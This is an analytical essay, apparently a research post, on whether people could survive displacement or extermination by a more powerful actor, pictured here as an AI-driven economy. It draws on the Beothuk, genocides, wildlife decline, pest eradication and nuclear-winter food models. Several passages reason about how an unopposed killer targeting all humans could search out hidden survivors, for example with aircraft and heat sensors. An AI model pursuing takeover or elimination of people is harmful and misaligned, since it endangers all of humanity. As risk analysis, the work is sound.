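In 1823, trappers found three starving Beothuk women who had come to the coast for mussels. Two soon died of tuberculosis. The third, Shanawdithit, lived among the settlers until she died of the same disease in 1829. Much of what we know about the Beothuk's last years comes from her. She said that her band had 72 members around 1811, that 22 of them died within two years, and that "hardship and want" had reduced it to 31 by 1819. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador gives 72 as the whole Beothuk population in 1811, down from about 350 in 1768. Adhikari treats the 72 as one band and thinks there were a few others, so the final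 decline may have been less steep than it looks.

Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributed. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador thinks tuberculosis was probably the most damaging disease and that violence can't explain such a sudden fall. Adhikari finds no evidence that disease had a serious effect until the final stage. A naval officer who met Shanawdithit's band in 1811 described its members as healthy, and Adhikari suspects the officer's party infected them. The archaeologist Donald Holly told Hakai Magazine that the main cause was the loss of livelihood, not the fighting.

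Adhikari calls the destruction of the Beothuk a genocide. From the 1760s, settlers often shot at any Beothuk they met, including women and children. In 1781, three armed men attacked a winter camp of probably more than 50 people and destroyed the band. Governors issued proclamations against the killing, but no court convicted anyone for it. Despite repeated warnings that the Beothuk might die out, the British government rejected or ignored proposals for a reserve and naval patrols.

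We can't confidently divide the deaths between neglect and killing, because few people recorded either. The two also reinforced each other. The coast still had plenty of seals in the late eighteenth century, but a Beothuk family that went to hunt them risked being shot. Violence could therefore cause far more deaths from hunger than from gunfire. The same could happen in the solar-panel story. Few protesters might be killed at the fence, but fear would keep everyone else away from the fields.

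Trade might have saved the Beothuk. Elsewhere in North America, European traders wanted furs from Indigenous hunters and so had a reason to stay on good terms with them. Pastore argues that the Beothuk could pick up metal for free and did not need to sell furs, so settlers learned to trap for themselves. Newfoundland also had no missionaries or government agents to mediate between the two sides. Adhikari adds that settlers had no use for Beothuk labour. The Beothuk had almost nothing that the stronger side needed, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts the same position for people in an economy run by AI. But trade did not guarantee safety, since many peoples who traded with Europeans still lost most of their members to disease and war.

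#### Survivors without a society

Shanawdithit was probably not the last Beothuk. She said about a dozen members of her band were alive when she left. Mi'kmaq and Innu traditions describe Beothuk people joining their communities, and in 1910 a woman named Santu Toney told an anthropologist that her father had been Beothuk.

DNA gives some support to these accounts. Carr (2020), in *Evidence for the persistence of ancient Beothuk and Maritime Archaic mitochondrial DNA*, compared maternal DNA from Beothuk remains with sequences from modern people. Most of the ancient lineages seem to have died out, but two Beothuk lineages continue. Foss, in *‘Still in existence’*, reports that some living people have sequences identical or nearly identical to the ancient ones. This is good evidence of shared ancestry, though they could also have inherited these sequences from relatives of the Beothuk who lived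 on the mainland long before 1829.

Adhikari therefore rejects the word "extinction", which would mean that every member of the group had died. The distinction matters for the Beothuk's descendants, and it also affects the comparison with a global catastrophe. The Beothuk who survived seem to have done so largely by joining neighbours who had food, which would be impossible if every human society lost its land.

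### How complete genocides have been

Adhikari uses "genocide" to mean destroying a group as a functioning society, which doesn't require killing every member. Some perpetrators have come close to wanting to kill everyone, however, and their campaigns are the best historical evidence about deliberate elimination. The shares below are rough. Historians disagree most about the Armenian figure, partly because they disagree about how many Armenians there were before the genocide.

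| Targeted group | Approximate share killed | How people survived |
|---|---|---|
| Armenians in the Ottoman Empire, 1915–16 | Half to three-quarters | Flight, absorption into other households, exemptions for some cities |
| Jews in Europe, 1941–45 | Two-thirds | Flight, hiding, rescuers, the defeat of Germany |
| Ethnic Vietnamese still in Cambodia, 1975–79 | Nearly all | Few known survivors |
| Tutsi in Rwanda, 1994 | Three-quarters | Hiding, flight, rescuers, the defeat of the government |

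Many Armenians escaped into Russian territory, and French warships rescued about 4,000 who had held out on a mountain near the Mediterranean. Muslim families took in others, mostly women and children. Some families acted out of kindness, while others forced those they took in to convert or marry. The Ottoman authorities did not deport most of the Armenians in Constantinople. Many of those who died were killed by hunger, thirst and disease during deportation, so even a deliberate campaign can kill largely by depriving people of what they need to live.

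The share of Jews killed varied widely by country. It was about 90% in Poland. In Denmark it was about 1–2%, because Danes warned their Jewish neighbours of the coming arrests and took about 7,000 of them by boat to neutral Sweden. Most of the Polish Jews who survived did so in the Soviet Union, beyond the reach of the German army. In Budapest, more than 100,000 Jews were still alive when Soviet troops captured the city in early 1945.

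In Rwanda, the killing lasted about 100 days. Some Tutsi hid in marshes, forests or the homes of Hutu neighbours, and others fled to neighbouring countries. The killing ended when a mainly Tutsi rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, defeated the government.

### Whether intent makes killing more complete

A simple comparison of these shares suggests that intent makes little difference. The Holocaust killed about two-thirds of Europe's Jews, while most of the population crashes recorded in the Brazilian censuses exceeded 80%, and few of those involved a plan to kill everyone. The worst famine in Cape Verde killed about 42% of the islanders, not far below the lower estimates for the Armenians.

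But the comparison doesn't account for time. The population of the Americas fell over generations, whereas the Rwandan killers had 100 days. Suppose the daily risk of death had stayed the same for every Tutsi still alive. If a quarter were alive after 100 days, about 6% would have been alive after 200 days and 0.6%, only a few thousand people, after a year. The death rate would probably have slowed, since the killers would have found the easiest victims first. But people in hiding need food, and hiding places become harder to keep secret as the months pass. If the killing had gone on for another year, most of the people saved by the rebels' victory would very likely have died.

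Cambodia allows a more direct comparison, because the targeted group and the wider population lived under the same rulers in much the same years. Under the Khmer Rouge, who ruled from 1975 to 1979, starvation, overwork, disease and executions killed about a fifth to a quarter of the population. The regime expelled most of the ethnic Vietnamese in 1975 and then tried to kill those who remained, nearly all of whom died. The comparison isn't perfect, because the remaining Vietnamese were a small, visible minority of perhaps 20,000 people, and the regime needed everyone else's labour. It still suggests that intent makes a large difference when victims have no way out and nobody intervenes in time.

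Most of the reasons people survived these genocides depended on someone the perpetrators did not control, such as a neutral country, a neighbour who was not a target, or an enemy army. A killer that had already defeated every army and was targeting all humans would face none of these, so survival rates of a quarter or a third are a poor guide to how many people would survive it.

Hiding would remain possible, and there is some evidence that the last few people can be very hard to find. William Cormack, an entrepreneur who wanted to help the Beothuk, travelled more than 300 kilometres through their territory in 1827 and met nobody. In 1828, three Indigenous scouts searched for several months and found no Beothuk either, although there were probably still some on the island. But these searches were made by a handful of people on foot. A searcher with aircraft, heat sensors and decades to look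 would do much better, and a group that must avoid being seen can't easily farm or increase in number.

The motive would also have to last. The settlers who shot Beothuk were mostly protecting fisheries and traps, and they had little reason to hunt down a family that never came near the coast. An actor that wanted only the land would likewise have little reason to hunt down people who stayed out of its way. No human genocide shows how far an unopposed killer would get against a whole species, but people have run extermination campaigns against rats, goats and other pests.

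## Other species: displaced by people or deliberately eradicated

People have more power over other mammals than any human group has ever had over another. They have put most of the world's land to their own use, usually without much thought for the animals living there, and they have also tried to wipe out particular species. This history is therefore evidence about both neglect and deliberate elimination, and it includes populations that died out.

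### How much people have taken

*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) maps about 132 million square kilometres of land. In 2020, people were using 64% of it as cropland, grazing land, managed forest or built-up land. The rest was wilderness, including barren areas where little grows.

People took a much smaller share of what grew there. Matej and colleagues estimated how much plant material would grow each year if nobody used the land, and subtracted what remains for other living things after people convert the land and harvest from it. The difference was 19% of potential growth worldwide, with 68% on cropland, 15% on grazing land and 11% in managed forest. (*Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites an older global estimate of about 33%.) Much of the land people use therefore still feeds wild animals, such as deer in timber forests and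 mice in wheat fields.

Wild mammals have still declined. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), they weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute, where the study's lead researcher works, puts their current weight at 60 million tonnes, about 70% less. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes.

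Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) reports that fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops allowed the total weight of mammals on land to roughly quadruple after 1850. Wild mammals became scarcer even though the food supply for mammals as a whole was growing. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of a similar danger for people.

Estimates of the total weight of wild mammals are rough, because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of land species and model the rest. Santini and colleagues proposed another method, which gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, reject that result as unreasonably high. Even if it were right, those species would weigh only about a twentieth as much as people and their animals.

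*Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* found that 18 common wild species in Kenya's rangelands declined by an average of 68% between 1977 and 2016, while the number of sheep and goats rose by 76%. The timing is consistent with livestock displacing wildlife, but it does not prove that livestock caused the whole decline.

### Many fewer animals, but few extinct species

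The Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) catalogue of threatened species, lists 96 mammal species as extinct since 1500, about 1.6% of those assessed, and another 29 as possibly extinct. A species can lose most of its members and still be far from extinction. This is especially clear at sea, where the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s but only about 2% of species have died out.

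The 1.6% is a minimum, because some extinctions take decades to confirm and others go unnoticed. *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (Fräßdorf, 2026) covers six Australian marsupials that IUCN listed as extinct in July 2026. The most recent specimen of any of them dates from 1965, and scientists first described four of the six in 2023 or later.

Most recorded extinctions also had little to do with people taking land. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) reports on research by Kristen Saban and John Wiens into 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. Most had lived only on islands, where invasive species such as rats, pigs or goats were the usual cause. On continents, habitat loss was the most important cause, and it is now the main threat to living species. Saban and Wiens therefore warn against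 using past extinctions to predict future ones. The low figure for mammals mostly reflects how many species lived on islands that rats and cats could reach, so treating it as the final result of displacement would be a mistake.

The island extinctions show how a refuge can fail. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports that 102 plant and animal genera, or groups of closely related species, have died out since 1500, and that 76% of them lived only on islands. A species confined to one small island has no population elsewhere, so a single new predator can wipe it out.

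Losing a resource can have the same effect. Parreys' thermal snail lived only in Lake Pețea, a Romanian lake fed by warm springs. Nobody was trying to kill the snails, but people pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014, and the wild snails were gone by that September. Attempts to breed captive snails failed, and the species died out when the last one died in June 2016.

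### How much habitat a species needs

Larger areas contain more species, but doubling the area does not double the number. Ecologists usually describe this with the species–area relation,

S = cA^z,

where *S* is the number of species, *A* is the area, *c* is a constant that depends on the region and the kind of organism, and *z* measures how quickly the number of species rises with area. If habitat shrinks to a fraction *f* of its original area, *c* cancels out and the share of species that eventually remains is *f*^z.

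With *z* = 0.25, a common choice, losing 90% of habitat leaves 0.1^0.25 = 0.56 of the species, so about 44% disappear. Losing 99% leaves 0.01^0.25 = 0.32, so about 68% disappear. The table shows how much the loss depends on *z*, which varies from place to place.

| Habitat that remains | Species lost if z = 0.15 | Species lost if z = 0.25 | Species lost if z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
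| 10% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 1% | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 75% | 90% | 96% |

As a rough check, suppose that wildlife could live only on the 36% of land that people don't use. With *z* = 0.25, about 23% of species would eventually disappear, many times the 1.6% of mammals recorded as lost so far. Part of the gap comes from assuming that nothing wild can live on a grazed hillside or in a timber forest. The formula may also exaggerate losses, because ecologists fit it to surveys that count a species when they find a single animal, while a species dies out only when its last animal has gone.

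The 68% figure is not the chance that people would die out if they lost 99% of their land. The first species to disappear are mainly those that live only in the lost area, whereas people live on every continent except Antarctica. The survival of a widespread species depends more on whether the remaining habitat can support a lasting population and whether that habitat keeps shrinking.

#### Delayed extinction

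Some species survive the loss of their habitat at first but will die out unless conditions improve. Ecologists call these species an "extinction debt". If habitat loss dooms 44% of species, and half of the doomed species that remain disappear every 50 years, then 22% of the original species will be gone after 50 years and 33% after a century. A survey at either point would underestimate the eventual loss of 44%.

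The giant tortoises of Pinzón, in the Galápagos Islands, show how long a wild population can last without replacing itself, although their problem was a predator, not lost habitat. UC Santa Cruz (2016) reports that invasive rats kept hatchlings from surviving in the wild for 150 years. Adult tortoises can live for more than a century, so some remained on the island throughout. After conservationists removed the rats, young tortoises began to survive again.

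People would have less time. If a group could no longer raise any children, after about 50 years even its youngest women would be too old to have more. After that, the group could recover only by taking in outsiders.

#### Refuges that are too small

Escudero, Buceta and colleagues, in *Extinction in population dynamics*, use a mathematical model to ask how large a refuge needs to be. Their animals live in a strip of good land and die if they leave it. They wander at random, and a number *D* measures how quickly they spread. Inside the strip, births exceed deaths by a rate σ. In a short strip, animals cross the edge faster than births can replace them. If the population is treated as a smooth quantity, it survives only in a strip longer than

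L_c = π√(D/σ).

For example, if *D* is 1 square kilometre per year and the population grows by 4% a year, the critical length is about 16 kilometres. If growth falls to 1% a year, the critical length doubles to about 31 kilometres. A refuge can therefore become too small without losing any land if hunger or illness lowers the birth rate.

Animals come in whole numbers, and a run of bad luck can kill all of them. When Escudero and colleagues include this in their model, extinction remains certain in refuges shorter than the critical length, but no refuge of finite size guarantees survival. A large enough refuge makes extinction unlikely if the animals inside compete only weakly, but if they compete strongly enough, extinction is likely however large the refuge is. These results apply to the very long run and do not give the chance of lasting a century.

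We cannot use the formula to work out how large a human refuge should be, because people do not wander at random across a border they know to be deadly. They might still have to cross it to find salt, medicine or someone to marry, and people in a small refuge would have to do so more often.

A refuge from one danger can also expose its inhabitants to another. *Where the wild things were* found that island mammals were more likely to survive on low islands, mostly small cays that served as offshore refuges. But they were less likely to survive where hurricanes were frequent, and rising seas now threaten the same cays.

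### Removing a species on purpose

Conservationists often try to remove invasive mammals from islands to protect native wildlife. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,550 attempts on 998 islands since 1872, nearly all of them against mammals. Of the 1,227 completed attempts with no later reinvasion, 1,081 succeeded, or 88%. In another 167 cases the animals came back. If those count as failures, the success rate falls to about 78%. It may be lower still, because people report failures less often than successes.

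The success rate of eradication was 96% for stoats, weasels and their relatives, 92% for goats and other hoofed mammals, 88% for rats and 73% for mice. Most of the successes against rats and mice relied on poison, while hunting was the main method against goats.

Ecologists generally expect an eradication to succeed only if it meets three conditions:

- The campaign removes animals faster than they breed, even when very few remain.
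- Every animal that could breed is at risk from the traps, poison or hunting.
- No new animals arrive from elsewhere.

Small, remote islands make all of these easier. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* cites a finding that nearly four in five successful rodent eradications took place on islands smaller than one square kilometre. Campaigns have since moved to larger islands and to inhabited ones, where the success rate is 82%, but nobody has cleared rats from a whole continent.

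#### Why the last few animals matter

Killing nearly all of a population can achieve little in the long run. Suppose an island has 10,000 rats and trappers catch a tenth of the remaining rats each night. Ignoring births, they catch about 9,000 in the first 22 nights. Reducing the last ten rats to one also takes 22 nights, with just as many traps to check each night.

If the trappers give up when 100 rats remain, and the rats double in number every three months, the island has 10,000 rats again after about 20 months. If they continue until ten remain, this takes only about ten months longer. The real recovery may be faster at first, because each surviving rat has more to eat. The survivors are also more likely to be rats that avoid traps or bait, so the next campaign may be harder.

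The global campaign against polio began in 1988 and reduced cases by more than 99%, but vaccinators could not reach every child in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. Recorded cases of wild polio rose from 6 in 2021 to 99 in 2024.

A human remnant would recover much more slowly than rats. If a killer missed 1% of people, and the survivors multiplied as fast as the Brazilian groups that did best, the killer would still have more than a century to look for them before they regained their old numbers. Hunters sometimes release a goat with a radio collar, because it seeks out other goats and leads the hunters to the last hidden herds. People also look for one another, and a radio call meant for other survivors could give away their location.

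#### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox shows that a campaign can reach every country. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its effort in 1967. The virus infected only people, so it could not persist in wild animals, and most patients had an obvious rash. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient, so they did not have to vaccinate everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. In 2011, international agencies declared that a similar campaign had eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease.

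Once a worldwide campaign is complete, the target cannot return from elsewhere, as it can after an island campaign. But a worldwide campaign has to find every remaining group, and hidden people lack the visible rash that revealed smallpox cases. The smallpox virus still exists in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, because governments chose to keep it.

#### Intent and completeness

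The figures for deliberate eradication and displacement differ enormously, but they measure different things. Island campaigns removed the target population in 88% of completed attempts, often on very small islands that conservationists chose because they expected to succeed. In comparison, 1.6% of mammal species are known to have died out in 500 years, but this figure counts whole species, most of which have many populations.

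The stronger evidence that intent matters is what happens when few animals are left. Farmers who clear a forest have no reason to search for its last mouse, but an eradication team does, because it has probably failed if it leaves two alive. Neglect can still wipe out a species when the damage covers its whole range, as it did in Lake Pețea.

### How far people resemble other species

People have advantages over the animals they displaced. They can move to another continent, store food for years, learn to grow new crops and share what they have. They can also recognise the cause of a shortage and try to stop it, whereas the tortoises on Pinzón could do nothing about the rats.

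But people are also large mammals that usually have one child at a time, and large mammals have tended to do badly. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* surveyed 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil. The mammals at an average site now weigh 77% less than historical communities would have, partly because larger species were more likely to disappear.

The Neanderthals are a closer comparison. They made tools, hunted in groups and lived across much of Europe and western Asia. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe, though researchers disagree about how much competition contributed. Some of their DNA survives in people alive today. Like the Beothuk, they therefore left descendants among the people who replaced them.

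Human expansion has also been slower and less complete than it could have been. The total weight of wild mammals fell by roughly 85%, but this took 100,000 years, and more than a third of the mapped land is still wilderness. Like other mammals, people need breathable air, fresh water and growing plants, which has limited what they could do to the planet without harming themselves. An AI's industrial expansion might not have that limit.

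Some species are alive because people decided to protect them. Wiens credits conservation with part of the recent fall in extinction rates. In the Caatinga, the sites with the greatest weight of mammals are in protected areas. *Large mammal population trends in Comoé National Park (1958–2022)* found that large wild herbivores in the West African park declined until 2010 and then recovered markedly.

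Introduced cats and foxes had reduced the numbat, a small Australian marsupial, to about 300 animals by the end of the 1970s. Captive breeding, fenced reserves and predator control have raised its numbers to between 2,000 and 3,000. It now lives in about 0.04% of its original range, and Fräßdorf warns that it could quickly decline again if people stopped controlling the cats and foxes.

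## Models of a world that loses most of its food

Most computer models of very large food losses describe a nuclear winter, in which burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot dims the sun for years, and harvests fail even in countries far from the war. Starvation deaths in those countries are much like deaths by neglect, since nobody fighting the war intends them.

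### From soot to starvation

The best-known estimate comes from an international team that linked climate, crop and fishery models in 2022. The climate model calculated how much a given amount of soot would darken, cool and dry each part of the world. The team used these results in a crop model to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and used the changes at sea in a fishery model to estimate the fish catch. They assumed that other crops would decline as much as those four, and estimated how many animals the remaining grass and grain could feed. They then calculated how many calories each country would produce.

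The last step turns calories into survivors. The team assumed that countries would stop exporting food, so each would have only what it produced. Inside each country, as many people as possible would get 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest would get nothing. If country *c* has *P_c* people and produces *F_c* kilocalories a day, then

survivors in *c* = the smaller of *P_c* and *F_c* / 1,911,

and adding up all the countries gives the world total. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and one grows enough for 15 million while the other grows enough for 5 million. If they trade, everyone can eat. If they don't, 5 million people starve next door to a surplus.

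The table shows the results for six wars, assuming people eat half of the grain they would normally feed to animals. The shares refer to a population of 6.7 billion, because the team used food data from 2010.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
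| 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In the largest case, the United States and its allies fight a war against Russia. The world's cropland would cool by almost 15°C on average, and the harvest of the four main crops would fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. More than 5 billion people would starve, but about 1.4 billion would still have food.

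That is a fifth of the population, close to what we would expect if the number of survivors were proportional to the food supply, since about 23% of the world's food calories remain. But the survivors would be distributed very differently from today's population. China, Russia and the United States would each lose about 99% of their food, while India would lose about 65%.

### Trade, sharing and adaptation

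The assumption that the food trade ends accounts for many of these deaths. Even with normal harvests and no war, ending the trade would leave about 5% of people, or some 350 million, without enough food from their own country. In the 47-million-tonne case, 2.5 billion people starve, although the world could feed everyone if people ate all the crops they now give to animals, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world.

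Assuming a complete halt to trade may be too pessimistic for a small war, but it is more plausible for a large one. Trade simulations suggest that after a war that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, most countries would lose between half and all of their food imports, mainly because the big exporters would have little left to sell.

The 2022 team also left out most of the ways farmers might adapt. Planting hardier crops where they were still suited could double food production in the largest case, though famine would still be widespread. If countries also kept trading and quickly scaled up foods such as seaweed and sugar made from wood, there might be enough for everyone. Much of this research comes from people connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that promotes such preparations. The research shows what is physically possible, but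 a starving country whose ports and factories have stopped working might manage little of it.

Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. The team left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and assumed, as in the simple multiplication, that no food would go to people who later starved.

### Testing the crop models

Other crop models give broadly similar losses. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* used six of them to simulate a war that produced about 5 million tonnes of soot. Harvests of the main crops fell by about 12% in a single year, four times the largest drop on record. In 2025, *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* simulated maize with another model, which included damage from ultraviolet light and let farmers switch to varieties that ripen faster in the cold. Maize production fell by 7% after the smallest war and, as PreventionWeb reports,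 by 80% after the largest.

Agreement between models is limited reassurance, because until recently nobody had grown crops in the conditions they simulate. For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew crops in chambers with controlled light and temperature. In a chamber simulating nuclear winter in the tropics, wheat yielded about 60% of today's global average. In a chamber simulating nuclear winter in a temperate region, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight.

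Crop models leave out this kind of failure, so they may overestimate how much grain temperate countries could harvest. People could gather some of the fallen wheat by hand, but a combine harvester would miss much of it. The experiment used only a few pots of each crop, so its yields are a first indication of what a field might produce.

### How much soot a war would make

Scientists disagree far more about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere than about how crops would respond. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot there would cool the world, but disagree about whether that much would reach it. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons generally don't. Ross thinks the laboratories'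 interest in a credible nuclear arsenal has shaped their position, but he accepts that some of the uncertainties they point to are real.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes how uncertainty builds up at each step from the bombs to the fires, the smoke, the climate and the food supply. Nobody knows, for example, how well a modern city would burn. The committee ran no models of its own and did not choose between the rival estimates. It suggested 2,000 warheads as a plausible number for a large war, less than half of the 4,400 in the 2022 team's largest case.

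This dispute matters for estimating how likely the 150-million-tonne winter is. It matters less for estimating how many people would survive if most of the world's harvest failed, whatever the cause. Someone who thinks nuclear winter is a myth can still use the model to estimate what would happen if countries lost 90% of their crops and stopped trading.

Some other effects of nuclear war hardly change the death toll. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that damage to the ozone layer could cause more than 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer in some cases, compared with the billions who might starve.

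### Farming without fuel, fertiliser or electricity

In a nuclear winter, people lose sunlight and warmth but keep their land. Withdrawn subsistence could leave them with both their land and normal weather, but without the supplies they buy for farming. The closest scenario in food models is a worldwide loss of industry, which a solar storm or a cyber-attack on power grids might cause.

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how losing industrial inputs would affect yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They compared yields across a fine grid of the world's farmland to estimate how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then calculated the yields that would remain without these inputs.

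Average yields fell by 15–37% in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed their remaining inputs. Once those ran out, yields were 35–48% below normal. Some parts of Europe, Asia and the Americas lost up to 75%, while most African countries lost much less because their farmers already use fewer inputs.

If the world's food supply fell by 35–48%, simple multiplication gives 4.3 billion to 5.4 billion survivors. More people could survive by eating the maize and soybeans that now go to animals. But more than half of the world's people live in towns and cities, and grain would be very hard to get to them without fuel or electricity. Many people could starve in cities while farmers a few hundred kilometres away had surplus food.

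The method probably underestimates the loss in some places, because it treats a mechanised farm that loses its tractor like a farm that never had one. A farmer in Malawi who works by hand has the tools and experience to do it, while a farmer in Iowa may have neither and may have a thousand hectares to plant. Moersdorf and colleagues also had to leave out improved crop varieties because there was no suitable worldwide data on them.

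Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, modelled both disasters together. They assumed 150 million tonnes of soot, no fertiliser and no machines, with working animals such as oxen pulling the ploughs. In the model, farmers planted winter wheat on over 700 million hectares of existing cropland and 120 million hectares of new cropland, mostly in the tropics. The harvest eventually contained 80% of the calories people need. But the animals ate a quarter of the wheat, and much of the rest was surplus in the countries that grew it and could not be traded, so the wheat met only 30% of human demand.

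Even so, 30% is higher than the 2022 team's estimate that a fifth of the population would have food in an equally dark world with its industry intact. Timing explains some of the difference, because the 2022 figure is for the second year, when farmers would have had little time to adjust. The rest probably comes from letting farmers change what they plant and where. That is encouraging for people who keep their land, but it means survivors would need to be free to plough up hundreds of millions of hectares.

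### Islands and shelters

In the largest nuclear winter, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Australia is an exception because wheat would supply almost half of its calories if it stopped trading, and in the 2022 model its wheat grew better than usual or only slightly worse. New Zealand also did comparatively well. Researchers who compared island nations ranked these two, along with Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, as the most likely to get through a nuclear winter.

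These islands would still lack many things. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all of its refined fuel, as well as most of its medicines and machinery. Farmers could grow rapeseed for biodiesel to keep some tractors running, but tractors and power stations eventually need parts that nobody on the islands makes. Both countries would probably also receive many refugees.

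A place that offers refuge from soot may still be vulnerable to a more powerful actor that wants land. Australia's strong sunshine, open country and small population are advantages when soot darkens the sky, but they could also make it one of the first places such an actor would cover with solar panels. Remote islands too small or cloudy to be worth taking would be safer from that danger, though few could support many people.

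People could also build refuges, such as bunkers with their own food. If the loss is temporary, stored food is enough. A person who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day needs about 220 kilograms of dry grain a year. Roughly 220 tonnes, which a large barn could hold, would therefore get 100 people through a ten-year winter, along with some vitamins and other foods.

If the loss lasts, people in a bunker have to grow food, which is much harder than storing it. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) calculates that feeding the United States on crops grown under lamps would take almost seven times the country's electricity production. That is about 10 kilowatts per person, day and night, so a bunker for 100 people would need a reliable one-megawatt power supply and spare parts for it.

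A sealed refuge can also run short of oxygen. From 1991 to 1993, eight people lived in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, and grew most of their own food. The oxygen level fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more. A bunker that can open its vents avoids this problem, but then depends on the outside air staying breathable.

### Rodriguez's three catastrophes

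The food models estimate only how many people can eat. In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the survivors of a global collapse would die out within about a generation. She considered three starting points, using a world population of about 8 billion.

| People killed at the start | Survivors at the start | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
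| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and a temporary change in climate | "Fairly unlikely" |

In each case she expects many more deaths after the initial disaster. If civilisation did collapse after half of humanity died, for example, she thinks fighting over supplies might reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. In the worst case, she expects natural disasters and disease to cut the 800,000 to tens of thousands over the following decades.

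Much of Rodriguez's optimism rests on a "grace period", when survivors live on leftover food and other supplies while they learn to farm, fish and hunt. Most people today lack these skills, and she describes well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. But between 1 billion and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and others would have time, books and tools. Leftovers that would last billions of people a year at most would last 800,000 people for decades, if the food didn't spoil first.

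People who lost their farmland would inherit far less. The world stores roughly nine months of food, so most of it could be gone before the population had fallen far. People with private stores or good defences might still have a grace period, but a much shorter one than Rodriguez describes.

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the initial disaster leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people. With so few people, a run of bad harvests or storms could kill the remaining groups. She spent only an hour or two on some of the topics behind this estimate, and she calls the work a first step.

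A commenter on the essay thought she was too pessimistic about the mildest case, because losing half the population would double the food, farmland and fuel for each survivor. The commenter also thought that the risk of extinction from war comes mainly from possible future arsenals, including billions of drones that hunt people down in their bunkers. On that view, weapons that search for survivors would endanger them far more than hunger and ruined cities would.

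### Many groups, one shared danger

Rodriguez also uses a simple calculation to show how hard it is for every group to fail. If there are *N* groups, each has a chance *q* of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

chance that all die out = *q*^*N*.

Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance of all of them dying out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. On average, eight groups would survive.

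The result depends more on the number of groups than on the number of people. If the same 8 million people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99^80, or 45%. Rodriguez considers 99% far too high for a group that large.

She warns that the calculation underestimates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. To see by how much, add a chance *c* of a common cause:

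chance that all die out = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*^*N*.

With *c* at 10%, the 1 in 3,000 rises to just over 10%.

Uncertainty about conditions that all the groups share has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each group's risk of dying out is 99%, as before, and a 10% chance that the world is harsher than anyone realised and the risk is 99.99%. In the harsher world, there is about a 92% chance that all 800 groups die out. The overall chance of extinction is then about 9%, even though no single event kills everyone.

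Rodriguez finds it hard to think of a natural disaster that would strike every continent equally, and she is probably right about droughts, storms and most epidemics. Her argument is weaker for a worldwide economy that keeps expanding, because the same pressure would eventually reach every group and would persist. If each year carried a 1% chance of a change that no group could withstand, the chance over a century would be 63%.

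### When the farmland does not come back

The models give fairly strong evidence that some people would survive a temporary loss of most food. In the models, even the most severe nuclear winter leaves enough food for more than a billion people. If that number were a hundred times too high, there would still be enough for more than 10 million. The soot would also fall out of the sky, so the climate would begin to recover within about a decade, and survivors could return to ordinary farming.

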